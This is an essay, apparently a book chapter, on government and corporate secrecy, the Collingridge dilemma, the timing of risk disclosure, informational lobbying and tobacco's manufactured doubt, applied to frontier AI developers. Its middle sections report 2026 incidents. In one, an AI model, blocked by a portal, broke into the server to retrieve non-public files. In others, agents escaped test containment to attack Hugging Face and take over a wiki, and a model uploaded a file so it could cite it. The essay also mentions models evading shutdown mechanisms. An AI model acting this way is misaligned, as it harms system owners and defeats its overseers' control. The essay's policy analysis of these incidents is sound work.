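In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), Sterre van Buuren asks how much of the conflict between nuclear weapons and democracy is unavoidable. She distinguishes between conflicts that arise from the weapons themselves and those that arise from beliefs about how to deter an enemy.

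| Conflict | Source | Would another strategy help? |
|---|---|---|
| One leader decides whether to use the weapons | The plan to retaliate within minutes | Yes. India plans to retaliate later, which could leave time to include more people |
| Leaders hide whether they would really use them | The belief that a threat has to sound sincere | Yes, if the mere existence of an arsenal is enough to deter |
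| Governments hide costs, accidents and past decisions | Very broad precautions against spies and enemies | Yes. Only some technical details need protection |
| Nobody can call off a nuclear war once it starts | The speed of the weapons and the few people needed | No |
| Nobody may be left to hold leaders to account | Their destructive power | No |
| Most people in danger have no vote | Their global reach | No |

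The second row is the least obvious. Suppose most voters want their country to threaten nuclear retaliation but never carry it out. A candidate who openly agreed with them would weaken the threat, so every candidate who supports deterrence has to sound willing to use the weapons. Voters can't choose the policy they want because they can't tell which candidates are bluffing.

Nuclear decisions need to be fast only when retaliating against an attack already under way, which is a narrower case than officials suggest. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days after a Soviet invasion of western Europe to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first.

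Van Buuren concedes that a less secretive strategy would mean accepting less certainty about deterrence. Since nobody can measure how much secrecy deterrence requires and a mistake could be catastrophic, governments have a reason to assume the worst and hide more. They also have less respectable reasons for secrecy. Van Buuren reports that the United States denied accidents and understated the cost of its arsenal. In *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, she adds that secrecy helped France expose thousands of civilians to radiation during its tests in Polynesia. As with Castle Bravo, the people who most needed the information were those the weapons had already affected.

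### Sagar on controlling state secrecy

Someone still has to decide which details need protection. Rahul Sagar argues in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) that the usual democratic controls fail here. Citizens cannot judge whether releasing a document would be harmful without seeing it, so they leave the judgment to the executive, the body they suspect of abusing secrecy.

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson propose making the policy public and keeping only its details secret. Attlee's government would have failed this test for sixteen months. Sagar replies that the executive can also claim that discussing the policy itself is dangerous. For half a century, American governments refused on these grounds to reveal even the total budget of the intelligence agencies.

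A legislature can instead appoint a few members to inspect secrets on everyone's behalf. But the executive controls much of what they see. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned from the press that President George W. Bush had authorised wiretapping without warrants. Sagar also thinks overseers from the president's party may help to hide abuses, while overseers from the other party may leak for political advantage. The overseers work in secret, so the public cannot tell whether they are doing either.

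Opening the files later avoids that problem, but the delay can be too long. Van Buuren cites an average delay of 57 years for American nuclear documents, by which time most of the officials responsible are dead.

Sagar finds that, in practice, democracies depend on leaks. Leaks do not require the executive's good faith, but they leave unelected officials and reporters to decide what the country may learn, and readers often can't check an anonymous source. He also sees no consistent way to legalise leaks, because the law would then let one part of the government reveal what another part had been told to conceal.

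Sagar is right that none of these controls proves to citizens that a secret is justified. But he sets a high standard when he concludes that citizens have no sufficient reason to trust their overseers. They have more reason to trust a committee on which the opposition can demand files, though it may sometimes fail, than a committee the president has chosen.

### When firms hold the secrets

The nuclear cases support a presumption that the public should learn what a dangerous technology can do, even if the details of how to build or misuse it stay secret. These two kinds of information are harder to separate for AI than they were for fallout. A map of contaminated islands helped nobody build a bomb, but attackers who learn that a model can find a certain kind of software weakness know what to try. Rotblat's analysis also shows that outsiders can sometimes infer a weapon's design from its effects.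 These are reasons to withhold particular findings, but they do not justify hiding the danger as a whole.

A frontier AI developer's secrecy is in some respects harder to justify than nuclear secrecy was, because nuclear secrets belonged to governments. However badly Attlee treated Parliament, he answered to it, and voters removed his party from office in 1951. Truman had won an election. Both could claim to keep secrets on the public's behalf and to weigh the danger of disclosure against the interests of the whole country. A developer cannot claim either, and what it knows about risks may not reach any elected official. Government archives also open eventually, whereas a company may never have to open its files.

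In other respects, an AI developer's secrecy is easier to overcome than nuclear secrecy was. The American executive had the legal authority to decide what was secret, and someone who revealed a classified bomb design could go to prison. A developer has trade secrets and confidentiality agreements, which a legislature can override within constitutional limits. Sagar's objection to legalising leaks is also much weaker here, because a law that protects an AI company's employees when they report a danger does not contradict any state decision to keep that danger secret.

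Most decisions about AI also allow more time than a missile attack does. Training and testing a frontier model takes months, so a developer usually has time to inform a legislature before release.

These advantages would shrink if developers told the government what they know about the risks and the government classified it. Officials would then know what the companies know and could act on it, which is an improvement. But the public would be in much the same position as British voters in 1950, and employees who spoke out could face prosecution as well as dismissal. A law that requires confidential reports on AI should therefore give someone outside the executive the power to challenge what officials withhold from the public.

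## The Collingridge dilemma and the timing of disclosure

The months that a developer spends training and testing a model help a legislature only if warnings arrive while it can still act on them easily. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued that knowledge of a technology's harms usually comes too late. In his view, people can easily change a technology when it is new but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

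One of Collingridge's examples was the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. The car's design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but the car is very hard to change.

### Entrenchment and cheap mistakes

Collingridge used the term "entrenchment" for the process that makes a technology hard to change. Other technologies and habits adapt to it, so people who want to change the technology have to change those too. A town that has built its homes and shops around driving can't simply give up cars, even if most residents would now prefer buses.

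Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe other reasons technologies become hard to change. Competing firms may all try to perfect the same design and stop asking whether a different one would be better. Forecasts can also fulfil themselves. If planners expect electricity demand to grow, they build extra power stations to be safe, consumers use more because more is available, and the forecast looks correct. Some technologies are inflexible from the start. Collingridge studied nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks and the US space shuttle, and found that these projects combined long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. The data centers that train frontier models have most of these features, though a model is easier to alter than a power station.

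Collingridge thought that attempts to predict a new technology's effects would fail, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo it quickly and cheaply. These conditions favour many small installations over a few huge ones, and low fixed costs over high ones. He admitted that flexibility is usually expensive, partly because it gives up economies of scale.

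If a developer hides its model's failures, a legislature cannot discover its own mistakes quickly. Secrecy spoils the policy experiments Dewey had in mind in the same way. Neither those experiments nor quick correction works for a danger whose first serious occurrence would be a catastrophe. For such dangers, Collingridge advised avoiding decisions that cannot be taken in small steps.

### Is the dilemma overstated?

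Croy thinks the Collingridge dilemma is a false one, because people are rarely either completely ignorant about a technology or too late to change it. The electric car was fairly new in 1990, but its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car had been in 1908.

Croy also argues that Collingridge's remedy, flexibility, requires some of the prediction that Collingridge considered impossible. Flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution. Croy would settle for developers including some easily corrected options among those they pursue.

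This criticism is convincing, and it makes knowledge of risks more valuable. If prediction is a matter of degree, a test result can be useful without showing exactly what will happen. For example, learning that a model failed to shut down in four of 500 trials would help a legislature judge whether a separate shutdown mechanism is worth its price, even though the result can't establish whether the model will ever cause a disaster.

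Genus and Stirling are more sympathetic to Collingridge. They complain that researchers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma but neglect the rest of his work, which they read as largely about accountability. He wanted people to judge a technology by how open and reversible its development is now, instead of by guesses about its eventual effects, and he wanted public scrutiny to continue after the technology was established. But he did not explain how to decide who counts as affected, or how people with little power could influence the outcome.

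### What disclosure can shorten

In Collingridge's example of the car in 1908, ignorance was shared, because nobody knew what effects the car would have. Ignorance can also be one-sided, as when a developer already knows something that a legislature does not. Collingridge was aware of the one-sided kind, since he listed rules that impose secrecy among the obstacles to exposing bias in experts.

Disclosure cannot end shared ignorance, because a developer can't publish what it has not found out. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects typically become evident only as people deploy it on a large scale and build it into economic life. Publishing early test results might help outside researchers discover those effects sooner, but they would still have to discover them. A developer can end one-sided ignorance immediately by disclosing what it already knows.

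Suppose a developer releases a model in January and finds a serious fault in March. By December, so many banks and hospitals depend on the model that withdrawing it would be extremely expensive. If the developer discloses the fault in March, the community has nine months in which it knows about the fault and can still control the model fairly cheaply. Waiting until October leaves two months, and waiting until the following January leaves none. Even the most honest developer could not have disclosed the fault in January or February, because nobody knew about it yet.

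Secrecy delays action during the months when replacing the model would cost least. If the cost doubles every three months, a six-month delay quadruples it. The developer chooses both when to disclose the risk and how quickly to sell the model, so it can make the model harder to withdraw while only its own staff know why anyone might want to. The dilemma Collingridge described can arise without anyone being at fault, but here citizens can object to the developer's choices.

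### When developers knew and when they told others

Several incidents in 2026 involved AI models that got into other people's computer systems, or put material on the internet, without permission.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party was told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
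| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, with warning signs from late May | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI confirmed its role about ten days after the attack | 16 July; OpenAI's role later in July |
| OpenAI agents take over a dormant German wiki | Spring | Some weeks before the press did | Unclear | Early September |
| OpenAI agents share work files over the public internet | April | Unclear | Unclear | 16 September |
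| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Unclear | Unclear | September, after a press report |

The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), which reports that the company blamed misconfigured tests. The May date for Google's test is less certain because its source is a brief item on the Ukrainian regional site bzh.life, *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026).

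A long gap between an incident and its publication can mean that the developer was slow to detect the incident or slow to disclose it. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing when Anthropic or Google found its breaches.

The Medicare case is much better documented. Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system, and the portal publishes statistics about it. OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the model found a way to run commands on the server and retrieved files that were not public. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

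The public heard about this 98 days later. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion for roughly the first 55 days, then knew about it for 29 days without telling Australia, and the government took the last 14. Late detection therefore accounted for more than half of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI found the intrusion only when the Hugging Face attack led it to search billions of old test and training runs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts".

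The way OpenAI reported the problem added to the delay. It emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public, and described the matter as a security vulnerability. Staff read the email almost 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the problem, which they rated "low" in impact. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. Meanwhile, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Australians could check this sequence only after 23 November, when a minister released almost 100 pages of messages at a senator's request.

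The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, announced that autonomous agents had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether OpenAI was also affected. Four days later, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen Hugging Face credentials, learned that they were already cancelled, and realised that its own agents were the attackers.

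*OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, reports that an OpenAI team had noticed by 26 May that models under test were reaching the open internet. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Risk knowledge includes what a developer has good reason to believe, and by that standard OpenAI had known for more than six weeks before the attack that its test environment did not reliably contain its models. It was ignorant until 20 July only if a company knows no more than its managers have concluded. A notice in late May about the unreliable containment could not have named Hugging Face as the victim, but it would have given officials a reason to ask about the tests.

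The German wiki episode is the clearest example of late disclosure. Reuters found that OpenAI officials knew about it and chose not to disclose it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports the company's reply that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that an attack that harms a third party is really different from something that looks to the company like a research finding.

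That difference matters more on the individual ground than on the democratic one. The owner of a breached system needs a warning to protect it, whereas there may be nobody to warn about a dormant wiki. But both cases are about equally useful to a legislature deciding how far to trust developers' controls. In September OpenAI also disclosed an incident from October 2025, in which a model that could not find a source it needed uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it. The incident seems to have hurt nobody, but legislators could not take it into account for eleven months.

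### The case for waiting

Early findings are often wrong. OpenAI said in an email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). A fuller investigation can also uncover what a quick one misses. In July, OpenAI responded to demands for details by promising a technical report once its review was complete, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, identified additional third parties whose exposed credentials the agents had used.

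The Medicare email is weak evidence for waiting, though, because OpenAI had already spent four weeks checking the facts. Secrecy also made public debate less accurate. On 24 September, Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that nothing OpenAI had published supported the prime minister's claim that the model wrote files to the server. OpenAI's unpublished email had said that the model created a small test file there.

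A company can publish early and say what it does not know. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew who had attacked it and while outside specialists were still investigating. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which would cause them little trouble even if it proved unnecessary.

Another worry is that premature alarm will produce bad laws, which then become entrenched themselves. Companies hire staff to comply with a rule, agencies build departments to enforce it, and firms that have paid for compliance may come to favor a rule that keeps out new competitors. A legislature that banned a whole class of models because of one mistaken test result might find the ban very hard to repeal. Breyer's concern about overcautious regulation and Collingridge's own argument both apply here.

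Collingridge's remedy, however, also applies to laws. Suppose a serious accident would do 100 units of damage, and a two-month delay would do 1 unit but give the developer time to prevent the accident. The delay is worthwhile if the reported fault has more than a 1 percent chance of causing the accident. A permanent ban that does 50 units of damage would need a chance above 50 percent. A preliminary finding with a 10 percent chance of being right would therefore justify the delay but not the ban. Legislators who received early, uncertain news could respond with measures that expire unless renewed. If they wait for certainty, the less damaging measures may no longer be available.

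Some reasons for delaying disclosure apply only to the general public. The Medicare portal stayed online until 15 September, so an announcement in August could have alerted attackers to an open vulnerability. This was no reason to keep the news from Services Australia, which could have closed it. OpenAI seems to have accepted this. Its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* adds that, the week before, the company had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

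### A rule for timing

A developer should disclose a danger before anyone takes the next step that would make it much harder to control. That step is often the developer's own, such as releasing the model or signing a contract to build it into public services, but it may also be a vote in a legislature. If neither is close, the developer can take longer to check its findings, but not indefinitely, because customers grow more dependent on the model every month.

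People whose systems or safety are at immediate risk should hear first, in private, from someone who confirms that they received the warning. At the same time, the developer should send officials a short notice saying how confident it is and what it has yet to check. The public should hear once publication no longer exposes an unrepaired weakness, or by a fixed date if the repair takes too long. Later corrections should be dated so that readers can see what the developer believed at the time of a decision.

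OpenAI already follows part of this order for flaws it finds in other companies' software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, it first reports a flaw privately and usually waits for the software maker's consent before publishing. That is sensible for an ordinary bug. But when a flaw reveals a danger to everyone, the owner of one breached system should not have a veto over what everyone else learns. Governments shouldn't have one either, since officials may want to hide their own slow response.

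OpenAI's voluntary rules for reporting misbehaviour by its models, published on 16 September, set deadlines for the cases where they matter least. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve, but it set no timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Cases that affect third parties fall into this last group, and for these the company promises only an initial notice "as soon as possible", as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains. OpenAI had known about the Medicare intrusion for a month when it published the rules, but did not include it among the six cases released with them. A full account of a complicated incident may well take months, but a first notice need not, so the law could set a firm deadline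 for it.

A deadline that starts only when the developer knows about a danger also gives the developer a reason not to look. OpenAI could not have reported the Medicare intrusion in June, because nobody there had read the records that showed it. Developers therefore need a duty to monitor as well as a duty to disclose, and the time allowed should run from when competent monitoring would have found the problem. Searching billions of runs afterward is slow, so it makes more sense to monitor models while they work. OpenAI has since added alarms that go off during a test if a model contacts the internet without permission.

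## Lobbying with privately held risk knowledge

A developer that monitors its models well learns about their dangers before any legislator does. It can then choose which dangers to mention when it lobbies legislators for the laws it wants. Informational lobbying means influencing legislators by choosing which facts to give them, and it requires neither a bribe nor a lie. A developer whose model has a shutdown fault could accurately describe its safety budget and its plans for outside testing to a senator without mentioning the fault.

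### Lobbying as a subsidy

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, doubt that lobbyists usually buy votes, because lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. They also cite an estimate that farm groups won votes on a 1985 farm bill with extra campaign contributions of only $180.

Hall and Deardorff's explanation of lobbying starts from legislators' lack of time. A senator cares about many subjects and has a small staff, while a lobbyist specialises in one subject and can supply research, news of other members' plans and draft amendments. They compare this help to a matching grant, which the recipient can use only by contributing something too.

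Suppose a senator's office spends 10 of its 40 weekly policy hours on AI. A developer's lobbyist offers a detailed amendment and an engineer to explain it. An aide moves six hours a week from a rural hospitals project to the amendment, so AI now gets 16 hours. The senator is doing more for a cause that she and the developer share, though her views have not changed. Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists usually gain influence by enabling this kind of extra effort.

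They think deception is uncommon, since lobbyists' aims are usually public and a lie can ruin a lobbyist's career. This is less reassuring when a developer holds the only evidence of a danger, because a lobbyist who leaves out a test result that nobody else has seen is unlikely to get caught.

Two parties may also share an aim only because one of them doesn't know a fact. If the senator opposes licensing because she believes frontier models are safe, she and the developer agree about the bill. But the developer may be helping her work for a policy she would reject if she knew about the shutdown fault.

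Public interest groups can offer legislators the same kind of help. Hall and Deardorff report that many of these groups gain access without contributing to campaigns, partly because they have a reputation for accurate research. But their research cannot cover tests that a developer has not published.

### When silence gives a firm away

Legislators might still learn something from what a developer leaves out. In 1981 the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman separately showed that, under certain conditions, hiding bad news does not work.

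Suppose each developer's model has a risk between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each developer knows its own figure, can prove it, and wants legislators to think it is low. If legislators assumed that a silent developer had an average risk of 0.5, every developer below 0.5 would publish. Those still silent would be between 0.5 and 1 and average 0.75, so developers below 0.75 would publish too. Legislators would then infer an average risk of 0.875 from silence, and the process would continue until only a developer with a risk of 1 had nothing to gain by publishing. Legislators would therefore learn every developer's risk without a law requiring disclosure.

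This result depends on legislators knowing that the developer has the evidence. In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed that the result fails if silence could also mean that the firm has no evidence to report.

Let *q* be the probability that a developer has evidence, and *t* the risk that legislators infer from silence. A developer with evidence publishes if its risk is below *t* and stays silent if it is above. The silent developers are therefore a mixture. A share 1 − *q* of all developers have no evidence, and their average risk is ½. A share *q*(1 − *t*) are hiding evidence, and their average risk is (1 + *t*)/2. If legislators reason correctly, *t* is the average for the whole mixture:

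*t* = [(1 − *q*)/2 + *q*(1 − *t*)(1 + *t*)/2] / (1 − *qt*)

This simplifies to *qt*² − 2*t* + 1 = 0, which gives *t* = (1 − √(1 − *q*))/*q*.

| Probability that a developer has evidence | Risk legislators infer from silence | Average risk that developers conceal | Share of developers with evidence that hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 24% |
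| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 9% |

Legislators in this model treat silence as a sign of risk. When half of developers have evidence, legislators raise their estimate from 0.5 to 0.59 for a developer that discloses nothing. That estimate is right on average across silent developers, but it is too high for those with no evidence, whose risk averages 0.5, and too low for those concealing evidence, whose risk averages 0.79. Even when 99 percent of developers have evidence, the most dangerous 9 percent of those can hide among the few that have none.

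A law could improve matters a good deal by making each developer list the tests it has run, even if it didn't require the results. Legislators would then know who has evidence, and Milgrom and Grossman's reasoning would apply again. If a developer listed a shutdown test but refused to give the result, legislators would infer that it had the worst result. When *q* is 0.5, the share of all developers that publish would rise from 29 to 50 percent, which includes every developer with evidence. Developers without evidence would benefit too, because legislators would lower their estimate for them from 0.59 to 0.5.

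The list would also weaken one reason for testing. Without the list, a developer that tests in secret can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. In the same example, legislators' average estimate is 0.41 for developers that have tested and 0.59 for those that have not. With the list, the average is 0.5 for both, so a developer that tested only to impress legislators would stop testing. The law would therefore have to require some tests as well as a list of them.

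Real legislators may also be less sceptical than the ones in the model. Lobbyists mostly visit allies, and an ally who trusts a developer is probably the least likely to wonder what it has left out.

A developer may want legislators to worry about its technology, for example because it sells defensive software or wants rules that its rivals would struggle to meet. It would then publish alarming results and hide reassuring ones, which are those below 0.41 when *q* is 0.5. If legislators do not know which impression a developer wants to give, they can't tell whether its silence is good or bad news.

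### When lobbying corrupts a legislature

Legislators need experts. Hall and Deardorff quote a senator's remark that lobbyists could tell him in half an hour what would take him hours to learn by reading. Congress needs someone to explain how a model gets around a shutdown mechanism, and the engineers who watched it happen are the obvious people to ask. Legislators who refused to meet them would probably write worse laws.

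The political theorist Dennis Thompson distinguishes bribery, in which an official gains personally, from institutional corruption, in which the official gains politically and serves the giver in a way that tends to undermine the institution's own procedures. The political benefit may even help the official do the job, and nobody has to have a bad motive. On this account, expert advice from a developer is not corrupt in itself, but it becomes corrupting when legislators depend on that advice for the facts they need to judge the developer's proposals, because they can then no longer expose weak arguments in debate.

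The law professor Lawrence Lessig is more concerned with whom legislators depend on. He thinks Congress should depend on the people, and that its need for money and help from private interests competes with that dependence. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes the journalist Matt Yglesias explaining how Lessig uses Hall and Deardorff's theory. Legislators arrive in Washington caring about several issues, need help with all of them, and spend more time on the ones that moneyed interests also support. In the example above, rural hospitals lost six hours because nobody with money offered help on that issue.

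These criticisms call for different remedies. Public money for more congressional staff would reduce the dependence that worries Lessig, but a senator would still not know about the shutdown fault. She would know about it if it were disclosed, but rural hospitals would still lose out.

A lobbyist might reply that everyone who talks to legislators, including unions and charities, selects facts, and that legislators hear from both sides. This is a good defence when the other side can find what a lobbyist left out. Critics of a frontier AI developer usually can't, and even rival developers, which have the expertise, lack its test results. Informational lobbying therefore corrupts a legislature to the extent that the lobbying relies on facts the developer has kept from everyone who might answer it. This can happen without public campaigns like those tobacco and oil companies used to create doubt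 about their products' harms.

### Lobbying and election money

AI companies have greatly increased their spending on lobbying. From July to September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to differences in the companies' accounting methods. In the first half of the year, OpenAI spent $2.22 million, almost double the amount a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, almost triple, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*.

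The amounts are still modest for companies of this size. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter on lobbying, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

Lobbying filings also omit the risk information that companies share with officials. OpenAI's filing lists cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and oversight of AI safety among its subjects. Readers can learn from it that OpenAI discussed these subjects with officials, but not which test results it mentioned.

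In the midterm elections, AI money funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a network that wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First, which wants stricter rules, says it spent more than $63 million. Its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it went to elections.

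The networks' most expensive clash was over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost his primary in June.

Early counts showed wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future and 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. These numbers are poor evidence of influence because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

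Some winning candidates do not share their backers' views either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. This fits Hall and Deardorff's doubts about vote buying. But a group that wants to prevent a law needs only some access, because stopping or diluting a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one, according to NDTV Profit.

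### Closed briefings

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately gave House Homeland Security Committee staff classified briefings on the cybersecurity implications of their new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic had held back one of these models, Mythos Preview, because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff. The committee later held another closed briefing with Anthropic before a public hearing, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*.

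There are good reasons to hold these meetings in private. A detailed account of what the models can break into might help attackers, and the committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, told Axios that such meetings help make sure Congress is "asking the right questions". But outsiders cannot check whether the developers also brought unwelcome results.

The companies also had reasons to show what their models could do. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities* reports that OpenAI demonstrated its new cybersecurity model at an event in Washington that same week. Both companies were working to get federal agencies access to their models. A demonstration that alarms legislators may also impress customers, but it reveals little about how well a developer controls its own models. A company has much less reason to show containment failures like those OpenAI noticed that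 May.

A committee could keep the technical details secret and still publish who briefed it and on what subjects. It could also ask the developer for a signed list of the relevant tests, including those the developer did not discuss.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A company that writes a bill for legislators saves their staff a lot of work. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require developers to test their most powerful models and report on them publicly. Only the Department of Commerce could block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. There would have to be a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in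 damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

On a favourable reading, Anthropic was using its expertise to help Congress regulate companies like itself. The company said the draft would put into law proposals it had published in June, which called for developers to disclose results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis (Anthropic, 2026). A developer that lobbies for compulsory disclosure is offering to give up some of its advantage over legislators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

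On an unfavourable reading, Anthropic was offering some transparency in exchange for weak enforcement. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the company had put its business interests ahead of safety. He thinks the draft could forestall stronger regulation and arguably makes it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Bullock considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. According to The Decoder, Amodei had called in June for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, without the draft's narrow conditions.

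The limits on blocking a model fit both readings. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock as suggesting that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers that a president could abuse against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But the lost business also gave it a commercial reason to want such powers limited. Its motives may well have been mixed, and on Thompson's account they do not settle whether the lobbying was corrupting.

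Within four days of the leak, Anthropic told lawmakers that the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked for federal minimum standards that states could exceed. The draft would have become public anyway if a member had introduced it, but by then its sponsors would have been committed to it. This is a good reason to publish the texts that companies give to legislators.

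But the critics could correct only what they could read. To judge whether the blocking power would work, legislators need to know how close models have come to escaping and how much warning the tests gave. The leaked text does not show how much of this information Anthropic shared.

Amodei's November proposals would help with this. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that they include independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers, who could confirm that a developer's list of tests was complete. Congress can also start without a new law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Even without knowing what a developer has found, a committee could subpoena a list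 of every safety test the developer has run on a model, then ask for the results that the developer's lobbyists never mentioned.

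## Industry-made doubt as a wrong against citizens

Manufactured doubt is public uncertainty that an industry creates about a hazard, contrary to what the industry itself knows. Tobacco and oil companies created it by making people less sure of what scientists had already published. A lobbyist who omits a test result, by contrast, keeps legislators from learning something new.

### Tobacco's open question

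In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, researchers produced malignant tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. The heads of the leading American tobacco companies met in December 1953 and decided to respond with scientific research of their own, as Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner recount in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018). According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public relations executive John Hill convinced them that supporting research was better than shunning it.

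On 4 January 1954 the cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to fund objective research. By then they had documented many carcinogens in cigarette smoke, according to the Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief summarising the findings in the government's later case against them. They had also agreed that none would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than the others'. Without that agreement, competition might have brought out some of the truth, since a company with a less harmful product would have had a reason to talk about harm.

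In 1954, scientists had not yet reached a consensus that smoking causes disease. In the government's case against the tobacco companies, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Kessler (2006) dated that consensus to the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. An honest company could have told smokers in 1954 that the evidence was worrying but incomplete. According to the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the companies' appeal, *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), they kept calling the question open for more than forty years while acknowledging internally that smoking causes disease.

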